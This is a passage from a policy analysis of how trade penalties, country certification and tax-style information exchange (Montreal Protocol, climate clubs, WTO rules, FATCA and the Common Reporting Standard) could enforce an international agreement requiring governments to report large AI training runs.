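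Members have since agreed to the Kigali Amendment, which extends the trade ban to hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, the amendment's trade measure is designed to increase the pressure on other countries once enough have joined, and the US Senate approved the amendment with strong support from both parties.

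### When joining becomes worthwhile

Barrett argues that a trade ban changes what is in a country's own interest. Without a ban, each country does best if the others pay to protect the ozone layer. A ban makes its best choice depend on how many others have joined.

A simple model shows why. Suppose N equal countries all trade equally with one another. Membership has a net cost of c to each country, and trade with each partner is worth g. If z other countries have joined, a new member pays c and loses its trade with the N − 1 − z countries still outside. A country that stays out loses its trade with the z members. Joining is better when:

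c + g × (N − 1 − z) < g × z

z > (N − 1) ÷ 2 + c ÷ 2g

Suppose there are 21 countries and membership costs as much as trade with four partners is worth. Then z must be more than 12, so a country will join if 13 of the other 20 have joined, but it does better outside if only 11 have. Either every country ends up in the treaty or none does. If membership cost more than trade with all 20 partners is worth, a country would stay out even if all the others had joined.

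*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) likewise finds that linking trade to a global problem produces at best a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what most of the others do.

Because reporting is a small burden, the tipping point for a reporting agreement would be only slightly above half. This means half of a country's trade, rather than half of all countries, because some countries are larger trading partners than others. Most trade in AI models involves American or Chinese companies, so if both the United States and China stayed out and members banned their models, a country that joined would lose more of this trade than it kept. The founders could delay the ban until enough large countries had joined, but they would still need another way to attract those countries.

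### Nordhaus's climate club

A complete ban is a severe penalty, and Barrett warns that threats usually become less credible as they become more severe. William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, tested a milder penalty. In his model, each club member keeps the price of emitting carbon dioxide above an agreed minimum and charges the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and let each decide whether membership would make it richer. He tried 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, with prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. In 38 of them, membership settled to the point where no set of regions could gain by joining or leaving.

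Without a tariff, no region joined. At $12.50 or $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2 per cent was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a tariff of 5 per cent achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible benefit. At $100, cutting emissions was so expensive that most regions preferred to pay the tariff unless it was close to 10 per cent.

In an example from Nordhaus, the carbon price is $25 and the other rich countries have already joined. Without a tariff, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion, partly by avoiding the tariff and partly by being able to charge it to others.

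These figures depend on the costs of cutting emissions, so they do not show what tariff would make a country report its training runs, but they suggest that a modest penalty is enough to enforce a modest demand. A reporting agreement also has an advantage over a climate treaty, because members can withhold their reports from non-members but cannot exclude them from the benefits of a cooler climate.

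Nordhaus chose a tariff on all goods because a tax on the carbon in each product would affect too little trade. Coal-fired power stations are a major source of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity. A tariff on AI products alone would have the same weakness against a country that exports few of them. A tariff on all goods would hurt that country more, but it would penalise farmers and carmakers for an AI company's failure to report.

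The model makes the large assumption that non-members don't retaliate. Nordhaus wants to change trade law to forbid retaliation, and he warns that his scheme could damage the world trading system. Iverson (2024) offers a version with weaker requirements for most countries. A small core group (the United States and the EU in his results) sets a high carbon price, and other countries face tariffs only if their own price falls below a fixed fraction of it. The core members of a reporting agreement could similarly exchange full reports with each other and ask other countries only for each run's developer, location and size.

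### Certifying countries

The nearest equivalent for AI comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models, in four steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards, and each sets up a regulator.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them. It can also monitor companies on behalf of a small country that can't afford its own regulator.
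3. Certified countries stop importing products that rely on AI from uncertified ones. They can also stop exporting AI chips and models to them.
4. After some notice, the organisation makes these trade restrictions a condition of certification.

The fourth step is meant to solve a common problem with sanctions, that each government would rather leave them to others. Under this plan, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this could work in reverse. If a large market left, others might follow, and the system could fall back to voluntary restrictions or collapse.

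They suggest that standards could require a licence for models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 FLOP. The developer would tell its own regulator about the training method, data and hardware before building the model. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need licences and would have to report customers who trained frontier models.

These reports would go to the developer's own government, which would not have to pass them on. Trager and colleagues chose this design so that an international body could not leak companies' secrets. Other governments would therefore know from the certificate that a country collects reports, but not what is in them. A reporting agreement would also have to require governments to exchange at least the basic facts about each run.

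The plan borrows from existing systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that country's regulator falls short of international standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. In 2022, 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. This increase is good evidence that governments change their laws to stay off such lists, but weaker evidence that money laundering has fallen, which Trager and colleagues say is hard to measure.

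### Applying certification to Runs 1 and 2

Suppose the company in Run 1 is Brazilian, Brazil is not certified, and ten other Brazilian companies sell AI software in Europe. The company in Run 1 sells nothing abroad, so it loses no sales under the ban. But the other ten lose their European customers, so they have good reason to press their government to regulate. If Brazil then passes and enforces the required law, the company in Run 1 has to report to its own government.

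This is unfair to the ten companies, which may have reported everything they did. It also gives members no influence over a country with no AI exports to lose. And the proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government that wanted to keep Run 1 secret could take direct control of it and call it military.

If the company behind Run 2 sold access to its model, the ban would stop it from selling to businesses and consumers in member countries. The EU can already restrict a single model, but it has to deal with each developer separately. With certification, members would judge the country once and apply the result to all its companies. But a company willing to report would have to wait for its government to change the law. An exception like the Montreal Protocol's, but for individual companies, would fix this.

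If the company publishes open weights, members can forbid their own businesses to use or host the model. As with an EU recall, this would have little effect on a developer without foreign customers or on copies people had already downloaded.

### What a border check can find

Customs officers can inspect a shipment of CFCs. The WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* explains that members must also license imports and exports of the chemicals. Officers can therefore ask for the paperwork. The AI equivalents of the treaty's three categories are harder to check.

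| What the treaty considered | Example with CFCs | Equivalent for AI | Could members stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chemical itself | A cylinder of gas | Paid access to a model, or its weights | Most business sales, but few downloads |
| A product containing it | A refrigerator | Software with the model inside | If they can find out which model it contains |
| A product made with it | A cleaned circuit board | A car part designed with the model | Hardly ever |

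Trager and colleagues want import rules to cover any AI used in developing a product, which includes the car part. Experts on the ozone treaty gave up on this category. An engineer can consult a model in an uncertified country for an afternoon without leaving any trace in the finished part.

A company could also hide where a model came from by taking the published weights from Run 2, training them a little further in a certified country and releasing the result under a new name. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods, and they expect export control methods to develop. Digital signatures can show who released a file and whether anyone has changed it, but they cannot prove that the first developer told the truth about the training.

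The ozone treaty's trade ban also became more painful the longer it lasted, because factories and repair shops needed new supplies of CFCs every year. A company needs to download an AI model only once, so a ban would not affect it until it eventually wanted a newer one.

### If the largest economies stay out

The United States and the European Community, whose companies made most of the world's CFCs, were among the first to sign the Montreal Protocol. Members could therefore ban CFC trade with non-members without running short themselves. The countries most likely to stay out of an AI agreement are the United States and China, which make nearly all the best models. Members that banned those models would have little to replace them with.

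This makes the threat hard to believe. Nordhaus's tariffs work partly because the countries that charge them gain from them, while a ban on the best AI models would hurt the country that imposed it. The United States could also retaliate with tariffs or by withholding chips and models, as it briefly did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. Barrett expects trade restrictions to provoke retaliation when the countries they target consider the agreement unfair, and China already calls clubs of rich countries unfair.

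A smaller threat can still work against a large country. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. According to Barrett, the EU then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start. But the EU had a WTO ruling in its favour, and it could do without Florida citrus more easily than without American AI.

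Trade measures would be much more useful if the United States or China were already a member, because countries such as Brazil or the United Arab Emirates would then risk losing access to a market and a supplier they badly need. A ban could help bring the remaining countries into an agreement that already included the United States or China, but it is unlikely to persuade the first of those two to join.

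### World Trade Organization rules

Members of a reporting agreement would also have to respect their trade treaties. The WTO's agreement on goods, the GATT, generally requires a country to treat imports from all WTO members alike and not to ban them. Its agreement on services, the GATS, also requires equal treatment of foreign countries, but the right to sell a service depends largely on what each government has promised for that sector. Trager and colleagues assume that these promises cover AI, but note that lawyers can dispute this.

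A ban on AI from uncertified countries treats WTO members differently, so it would need an exception. Both agreements allow measures necessary to protect life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protection for local companies. To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO judges consider how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how severely it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

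Trager and colleagues think their restrictions would probably pass if they reduced the risks from AI and followed international standards, but that is too optimistic for a ban meant to obtain reports. A report protects people only if a government acts on it, so the ban's link to life and health is indirect. Members also have a less restrictive option for Run 2, because they can require a report from the company itself, as the EU does. The ban is easier to defend for Run 1, where members have no such option, but they would be blocking other companies' products to learn about one company's training.

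A WTO dispute about shrimp shows how members could make a trade ban easier to defend. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but objected that the United States required other countries to adopt essentially its own rules and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then made its requirements more flexible and tried to negotiate with the rest, and in 2001 the Appellate Body let the ban stand. An AI ban would therefore be easier to defend if members first offered talks to every country and accepted any system that produced equivalent reports.

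A security exception also lets a government take action that it considers "necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but a measure like this one qualifies only during a war or other emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel held that judges can check whether such an emergency exists. The exception also covers action to carry out obligations under the UN Charter, which would include sanctions ordered by the Security Council if neither the United States nor China vetoed them.

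A separate agreement on technical barriers to trade allows safety requirements for products and favours those based on international standards. Trager and colleagues expect the organisation they propose to supply these standards. The standards would have less authority if the countries that make most of the world's AI had refused to help write them.

Nordhaus's tariff on all goods would be the hardest to defend, and he proposes to amend trade law instead of relying on an exception. But every WTO member, including the countries that would pay the tariff, must accept any change to the GATT's basic rules on equal treatment and maximum tariffs.

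Even a clear ruling might not settle a dispute. The WTO's Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments. Since then, a government that loses before a panel has been able to delay the ruling by appealing. Members of a reporting agreement could use that delay to keep an unlawful ban in place, and the United States or China could use it to keep retaliatory tariffs.

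## Bank account reporting, from American demand to mutual exchange

In 2010, Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) to make foreign banks report accounts held by Americans. The law penalizes only banks that refuse, whereas a trade ban hurts every exporter in a country. Congress didn't ask other governments first, but more than a hundred later signed agreements to help carry out the law. Many of them now also report accounts to one another, though the United States still gives them less information than it receives.

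### A deduction from payments

Owning a foreign bank account is legal, but the owner generally has to declare the income from it at home. The home tax authority can't easily check whether the owner has done so, because the bank is in another country. Parrinello (2026) reports in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* that before the reforms of the past decade, owners failed to declare more than 90 per cent of their offshore financial wealth.

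FATCA puts pressure on foreign banks through their American income. The *Internal Revenue Code* requires anyone who pays a foreign bank certain kinds of American income, such as interest, to withhold 30 per cent as tax unless the bank has agreed to report. A bank that had not agreed and earned $100 million a year in interest on American bonds would lose $30 million, even if it had only one American customer. The US government doesn't need a foreign court to collect this money, because the payer withholds it before the income reaches the bank.

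A bank that agrees has to find out which accounts belong to Americans, or to foreign companies with substantial American owners. Every year it reports each holder's name, address and tax number, the account number, the balance, and the money paid in and out. It can ignore an individual's deposits if they total $50,000 or less. The Treasury can count banks in the same group as one bank for this limit, but an American with $40,000 in each of ten unrelated banks would still go unreported. A compute threshold has the same weakness when a developer splits a run between unrelated cloud providers.

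The law also makes banks put pressure on each other. A participating bank must withhold 30 per cent of certain payments it passes on to banks that haven't agreed to report, or to customers who won't identify themselves. If local law forbids a report, the bank must ask the customer to waive that protection, and close the account if the customer refuses. A bank can avoid most of this work by showing that it has no American customers, which gives it a reason to turn Americans away. Cloud providers might likewise turn away foreign developers if reporting on them were expensive.

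### Why other governments signed

Privacy or bank secrecy laws could prevent many foreign banks from sending customers' details to the US government. Their own governments could solve this by having the banks report to the local tax authority, which would pass the information on. The US Treasury's model agreement mentions both the legal obstacles and the burden on banks. A bank in a country with an agreement normally avoids the 30 per cent deduction if it follows the local rules. Parrinello counts 113 countries with such agreements by 2022.

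Governments probably signed mainly to protect their banks, but some also got information in return. The Treasury offered two versions of the agreement. The United States would share information only under the reciprocal version, which covered what it already collected on American accounts held by the other country's residents. The Tax Adviser (2012) explains that this version was only for countries that already had a tax treaty or information exchange agreement with the United States and could keep the information confidential. The United States decided case by case which countries qualified.

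In the *FATCA Reciprocal Model 1A Agreement* (2014), the United States also promised to pursue "equivalent levels of exchange", but it has not reached them. It mostly sends information about interest and other American income, without account balances or the names of the people behind a company. A French tax official might therefore learn that a Parisian earned interest in Miami, but not how much was in the account or that she also owned a Delaware company with its own account. The OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025) calls the American promise a "political commitment", which seems fair because Congress never had to honour it.

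A government that agrees to report training runs in return for a promise to receive reports later could have the same experience. Insisting that both governments start reporting on the same day would be safer.

### The Common Reporting Standard

Other governments soon wanted the same information about their own residents. At the request of the G20, a group of large economies, the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard in 2014. Under the standard, banks, investment funds and some insurers identify accounts held by residents of other participating countries. They tell their own tax authority who holds each account, its balance, and the income from interest, dividends and sales of investments. Once a year, the authority sends this information to the countries where the holders live. If an account belongs to a company that mainly holds investments, the bank must also name the people who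 own the company. It doesn't have to do this for companies that do ordinary business.

According to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025), 116 countries and territories had begun automatic exchanges by December 2025, and 13 more had committed to start by 2028. Exchanges in 2024 covered 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion. Of the 108 countries and territories that had been through a first review of how the system worked in practice, 68 were on track, 19 needed substantial improvement and 21 had fundamental deficiencies.

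The United States does not take part and relies on its FATCA agreements instead. China and the United Arab Emirates do take part, and in 2025 each sent data to 81 partners. China's participation makes it hard to argue that it objects to automatic, reciprocal reporting as such. It doesn't mean China would report its training runs, though, since a list of foreigners' bank accounts reveals little about China's government or technology.

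Governments must show that they can protect the data. The Global Forum, the international body that monitors the standard, assesses each country's safeguards before that country receives any data and again afterwards. A country with a serious problem must fix it before receiving more. Curaçao suspended its exchanges in 2025 while it reviewed its safeguards. Recipients may use the data only for the purposes, mainly tax, set out in the exchange agreement.

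All the data travel through a transmission system that the Global Forum manages, but Parrinello notes that only the two governments in an exchange can observe it. This arrangement is useful for a reporting agreement on AI because the American government objects to centralised control by international bodies. Governments can use a common form and a secure channel without giving anyone a central file of all the reports. They would probably still want some outside review, which the current administration might also dislike.

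Reciprocity can exclude poor countries that don't have the staff or computer systems to collect and protect the data, but some have joined. OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025* counts 54 developing countries among the 129 that have committed to exchanging data, and 41 of the 54 have started. A country with no large training runs could also take part. In the tax system, if a country's banks have looked and found no accounts to report to a partner, that counts as an exchange. Portugal could likewise certify that it had no large runs and receive other members' reports.

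### Where the money moved

Before automatic exchange, governments tried treaties under which tax havens answered questions about particular people. In April 2009 the G20 threatened havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, but almost a third of that year's treaties were with other havens. Officials also needed a well-documented suspicion about a named taxpayer before requesting information. The United States made only 894 requests under its treaties from 2006 to 2010, while one Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

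Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, measured what the treaties did to deposits. They obtained confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects data from central banks, on how much the residents of each country held in each of 13 havens. The figures were quarterly, from late 2003 to mid-2011. They estimated this equation:

log(D) = α + β × S + γ + θ + ε

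D is the deposits that one country's residents hold in one haven in a given quarter. S is 1 if the two have a treaty and 0 if they don't. γ accounts for lasting differences between pairs of countries, such as distance, and θ for changes that affect every pair, such as the financial crisis. α is a constant, and ε is whatever the other terms don't explain. The effect of a treaty is β, which came out at −0.1156 for depositors from countries that were not themselves havens:

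e^(−0.1156) − 1 = −0.109, or a fall of about 11 per cent

Some of the deposits belonged to multinational companies, which had no reason to react to the treaties. If tax evaders owned about half the money, their deposits fell by roughly 22 per cent.

Most of this money apparently stayed offshore. When a country such as France signed one more treaty, its residents' deposits rose by about 1.2 per cent in each haven with which it had no treaty. Total deposits in the havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. Cyprus signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard and its deposits grew by 60 per cent, while Guernsey signed 19 and its deposits fell by 15 per cent. Johannesen and Zucman also describe a wealth manager who was recorded advising one of France's richest people to move undeclared Swiss money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France.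 They conclude that many countries should sign a single agreement instead of adding treaties one at a time.

The Common Reporting Standard was much closer to this. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, found that it reduced foreign deposits in havens by 11.5 per cent. They used the same kind of banking data, from late 2014 to September 2017, and compared havens with other countries before and after each passed its reporting law. In the working paper, they also compared the United States with other countries that aren't havens, and estimated that foreign deposits in the United States were 10.9 per cent higher after the standard took effect than they would otherwise have been. NHH (2021), a Norwegian business school, gives the published amounts as about $45 billion less in havens and $55 billion more in the United States.

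The finding about the United States is the weaker of the two. Only one country received the supposed inflow, so anything else that made American accounts attractive at the time could have produced the same result. For example, the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in December 2015, while European rates were near or below zero. The money leaving the havens also can't account for the whole American increase. Tax Justice Network (2017), a campaign group, found a similar pattern in earlier investment data and also blamed the American refusal to reciprocate. The explanation is plausible, since some account holders value secrecy, but neither study traced individual people's money.

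### What later research changed

The first estimate for havens was probably too low. *Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2023) put the average fall in haven deposits at 26 per cent. A separate study summarised by the EU Tax Observatory, a research group, found a fall of 25 per cent under automatic exchange in general and a much smaller one under treaties that provided for exchange only on request.

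Countries varied widely around these averages. Alstadsæter and colleagues studied records of every bank transfer into Norway from 41 havens between 2014 and 2018. They compared accounts whose owners were based in the same haven as the bank with accounts owned from a different haven, such as a Swiss account held by a Cayman Islands company. The new standard exposed the people behind the second group. Transfers to Norway from those accounts rose by up to 73 per cent where the haven enforced the standard strictly, but did not change where enforcement was weak. The receiving country mattered too, and haven deposits fell almost twice as much for residents of countries with highly digitised tax offices.

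Alstadsæter and colleagues acknowledge that countries with strict enforcement may differ from the others in ways that also affect transfers. But such differences would not easily explain the complete lack of response in the weakly enforced havens. A country that joined a reporting agreement on AI but never checked its companies' reports could attract developers just as a non-member could, while still receiving other members' reports.

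A reporting system should also be judged by how much it reveals to governments, not only by how much moves. Parrinello reports that the total amount of offshore wealth has not fallen since the standard began, yet a study with the Danish tax authority estimated that automatic exchange had closed about 70 per cent of Denmark's offshore tax gap. Many people left their money where it was, and their tax office could now see it. The goal of a reporting agreement is much the same, with developers continuing their runs while governments know about them. Denmark may be unusually good at using the data, though, and the wealth that havens report is still about 40 per cent below the estimated total.

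Deposits are also much easier to move than data centres, so the studies are a better guide to rented computing, as in Run 3, than to companies that own their clusters.

Some people moved their money into other kinds of assets instead of other countries. About 9 per cent of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British property, which the standard didn't cover. Earlier research reviewed by Casi and colleagues found that Americans responded to FATCA by buying property and art, and that more of them gave up their citizenship. A developer could similarly avoid reporting by keeping each run just below the threshold.

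### From accounts to training runs

Several parts of the tax system have a close equivalent in AI.

| Tax reporting | Training runs | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Cloud provider | Well, since both know the customer and keep records |
| Account and its balance | Run and its FLOP | Fairly well, but a run can be over in a month |
| 30 per cent held back from a payment | Lost sales or a refusal to supply chips | Well, if the company needs that market or those chips |
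| Holder's home government | Governments of the other members | Badly |

The last row is a problem because of who receives the information. Under the tax rules, a bank's report ends up with the government of the country where the customer lives, which has an obvious right to tax that person. If an Emirati company rented a cluster in Japan, the same rules would send the report to the Emirates, which might find it useful, but the other members would learn nothing. The rules work better for Run 4, because the country with the data centre would inform the parent company's government. To cover foreign developers, members would have to agree that each report goes to all of them. A government would then have to reveal its own companies' activities, whereas the tax rules only require it to share information about foreigners' accounts.

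The timing would also have to change. Tax authorities exchange each calendar year's data the following September. If the company in Run 3 trained its model in January 2025, other governments would learn of it in September 2026, about 20 months later. A provider should instead report when the customer signs the lease, as in the unfinished American proposal for cloud companies.

Members could copy the 30 per cent deduction almost exactly for Run 2. Business customers, app stores and card companies in member countries would hold back 30 per cent of what they owed a developer that had failed to report a large run. If the developer earned $1 billion a year in those countries, it would lose $300 million a year until it reported. Members wouldn't need to collect a fine abroad, and their customers could keep using the model. WTO members would have to defend the deduction under the same trade rules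 as a ban, but it would be easier to justify because it would apply only to companies that had not reported. It would do nothing about free open weights or Run 1, because there would be no payment to reduce.

The rule that makes banks put pressure on other banks has an equivalent in the supply of chips. A chip seller could require data centre operators that still need its chips to refuse large jobs from customers who won't agree to a report.

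### Developers who report on themselves

A developer with its own data centre has no cloud provider to report on it. The tax system has a similar gap. Parrinello describes research on leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man. The bank itself did not have to report 81 per cent of the wealth it held for customers from participating countries. The funds, trust companies and other small firms that had placed the money there had to report it instead. Some of the clients controlled these firms and were in effect reporting on themselves.

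Parrinello's solution makes the bank report every account it holds. A company that trains in its own building has no equivalent of the bank. The nearest substitutes are the chip supplier, the landlord and the power company, but none of them would normally know what the chips were computing. In Run 1, self-reporting would therefore depend on the company's own government checking the figures.

That government may not want to help. Two governments that exchange bank data both gain, because each wants to find the money its own taxpayers hide abroad. But governments treat the most capable AI as a matter of national security, and a government may want to conceal a training run even more than the developer does. FATCA avoided a similar conflict by exempting payments that belong to foreign governments and central banks. An AI agreement that exempted government projects in the same way would miss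 the runs that other governments most wanted to know about, but some governments would refuse to join without that exemption.

### What governments could safely exchange

One compromise is for a developer to give its own government a full report, and for that government to send the other members a short notice. The notice could contain:

- the developer's name and its ultimate parent company;
- the country and region of each data centre;
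- the size of the run within a range, such as 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP;
- the quarters in which training should start and finish;
- the general purpose of the model, and whether the developer plans safety tests;
- an official whom other governments can contact.

The ranges matter because an exact figure can reveal the size of the cluster. If a notice gave 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP and 30 days, anyone could divide one by the other, assume 40 per cent use, and arrive at 100,000 H100-equivalents. If it gave only the range above and a single quarter, the reader could work out a minimum:

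10^26 ÷ (90 days × 86,400 seconds) = 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP per second

1.3 × 10^19 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = about 32,000 H100-equivalents

The true number could be several times higher. However, ranges would make it harder to notice a run split between countries, so each authority would need to keep exact figures to compare when the same developer appeared in two places.

The notice should leave out code, training data, the model's design and weights, and the site's security arrangements. It should also leave out detailed test results, because a description of what a model can do in a cyberattack could help an attacker.

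As in the tax system, recipients would have to protect the notices and use them only for agreed purposes. A Chinese developer would want a promise that no government would use its notice to decide which companies to deny chips, and an American developer would want a promise that no government would pass its plans to a competitor. Reviewers can check a country's laws and computer security, but not whether an official who has read a notice later uses it in another job. The best protection is therefore to include little that would do harm if it leaked. Satellites can already find many of the largest sites. The notice would add the developer's name and the approximate date of its next model, which is commercially sensitive for a few months and then mostly public.

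Members could request more information after receiving a notice. Requests worked badly under the tax treaties largely because officials had to know already whom to ask about. An automatic notice would give officials a name, a region and a date, so they could ask a specific question about safety tests or ownership. The developer's government could still refuse, but the other members would know it had.

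A government outside the agreement might exchange notices on the same terms without becoming a member. Its willingness to do so would depend on what it received in return. China would learn about few of the largest runs from European notices alone. If the United States also sent notices, China would learn about many of them and have a much better reason to report a Run 1 of its own.
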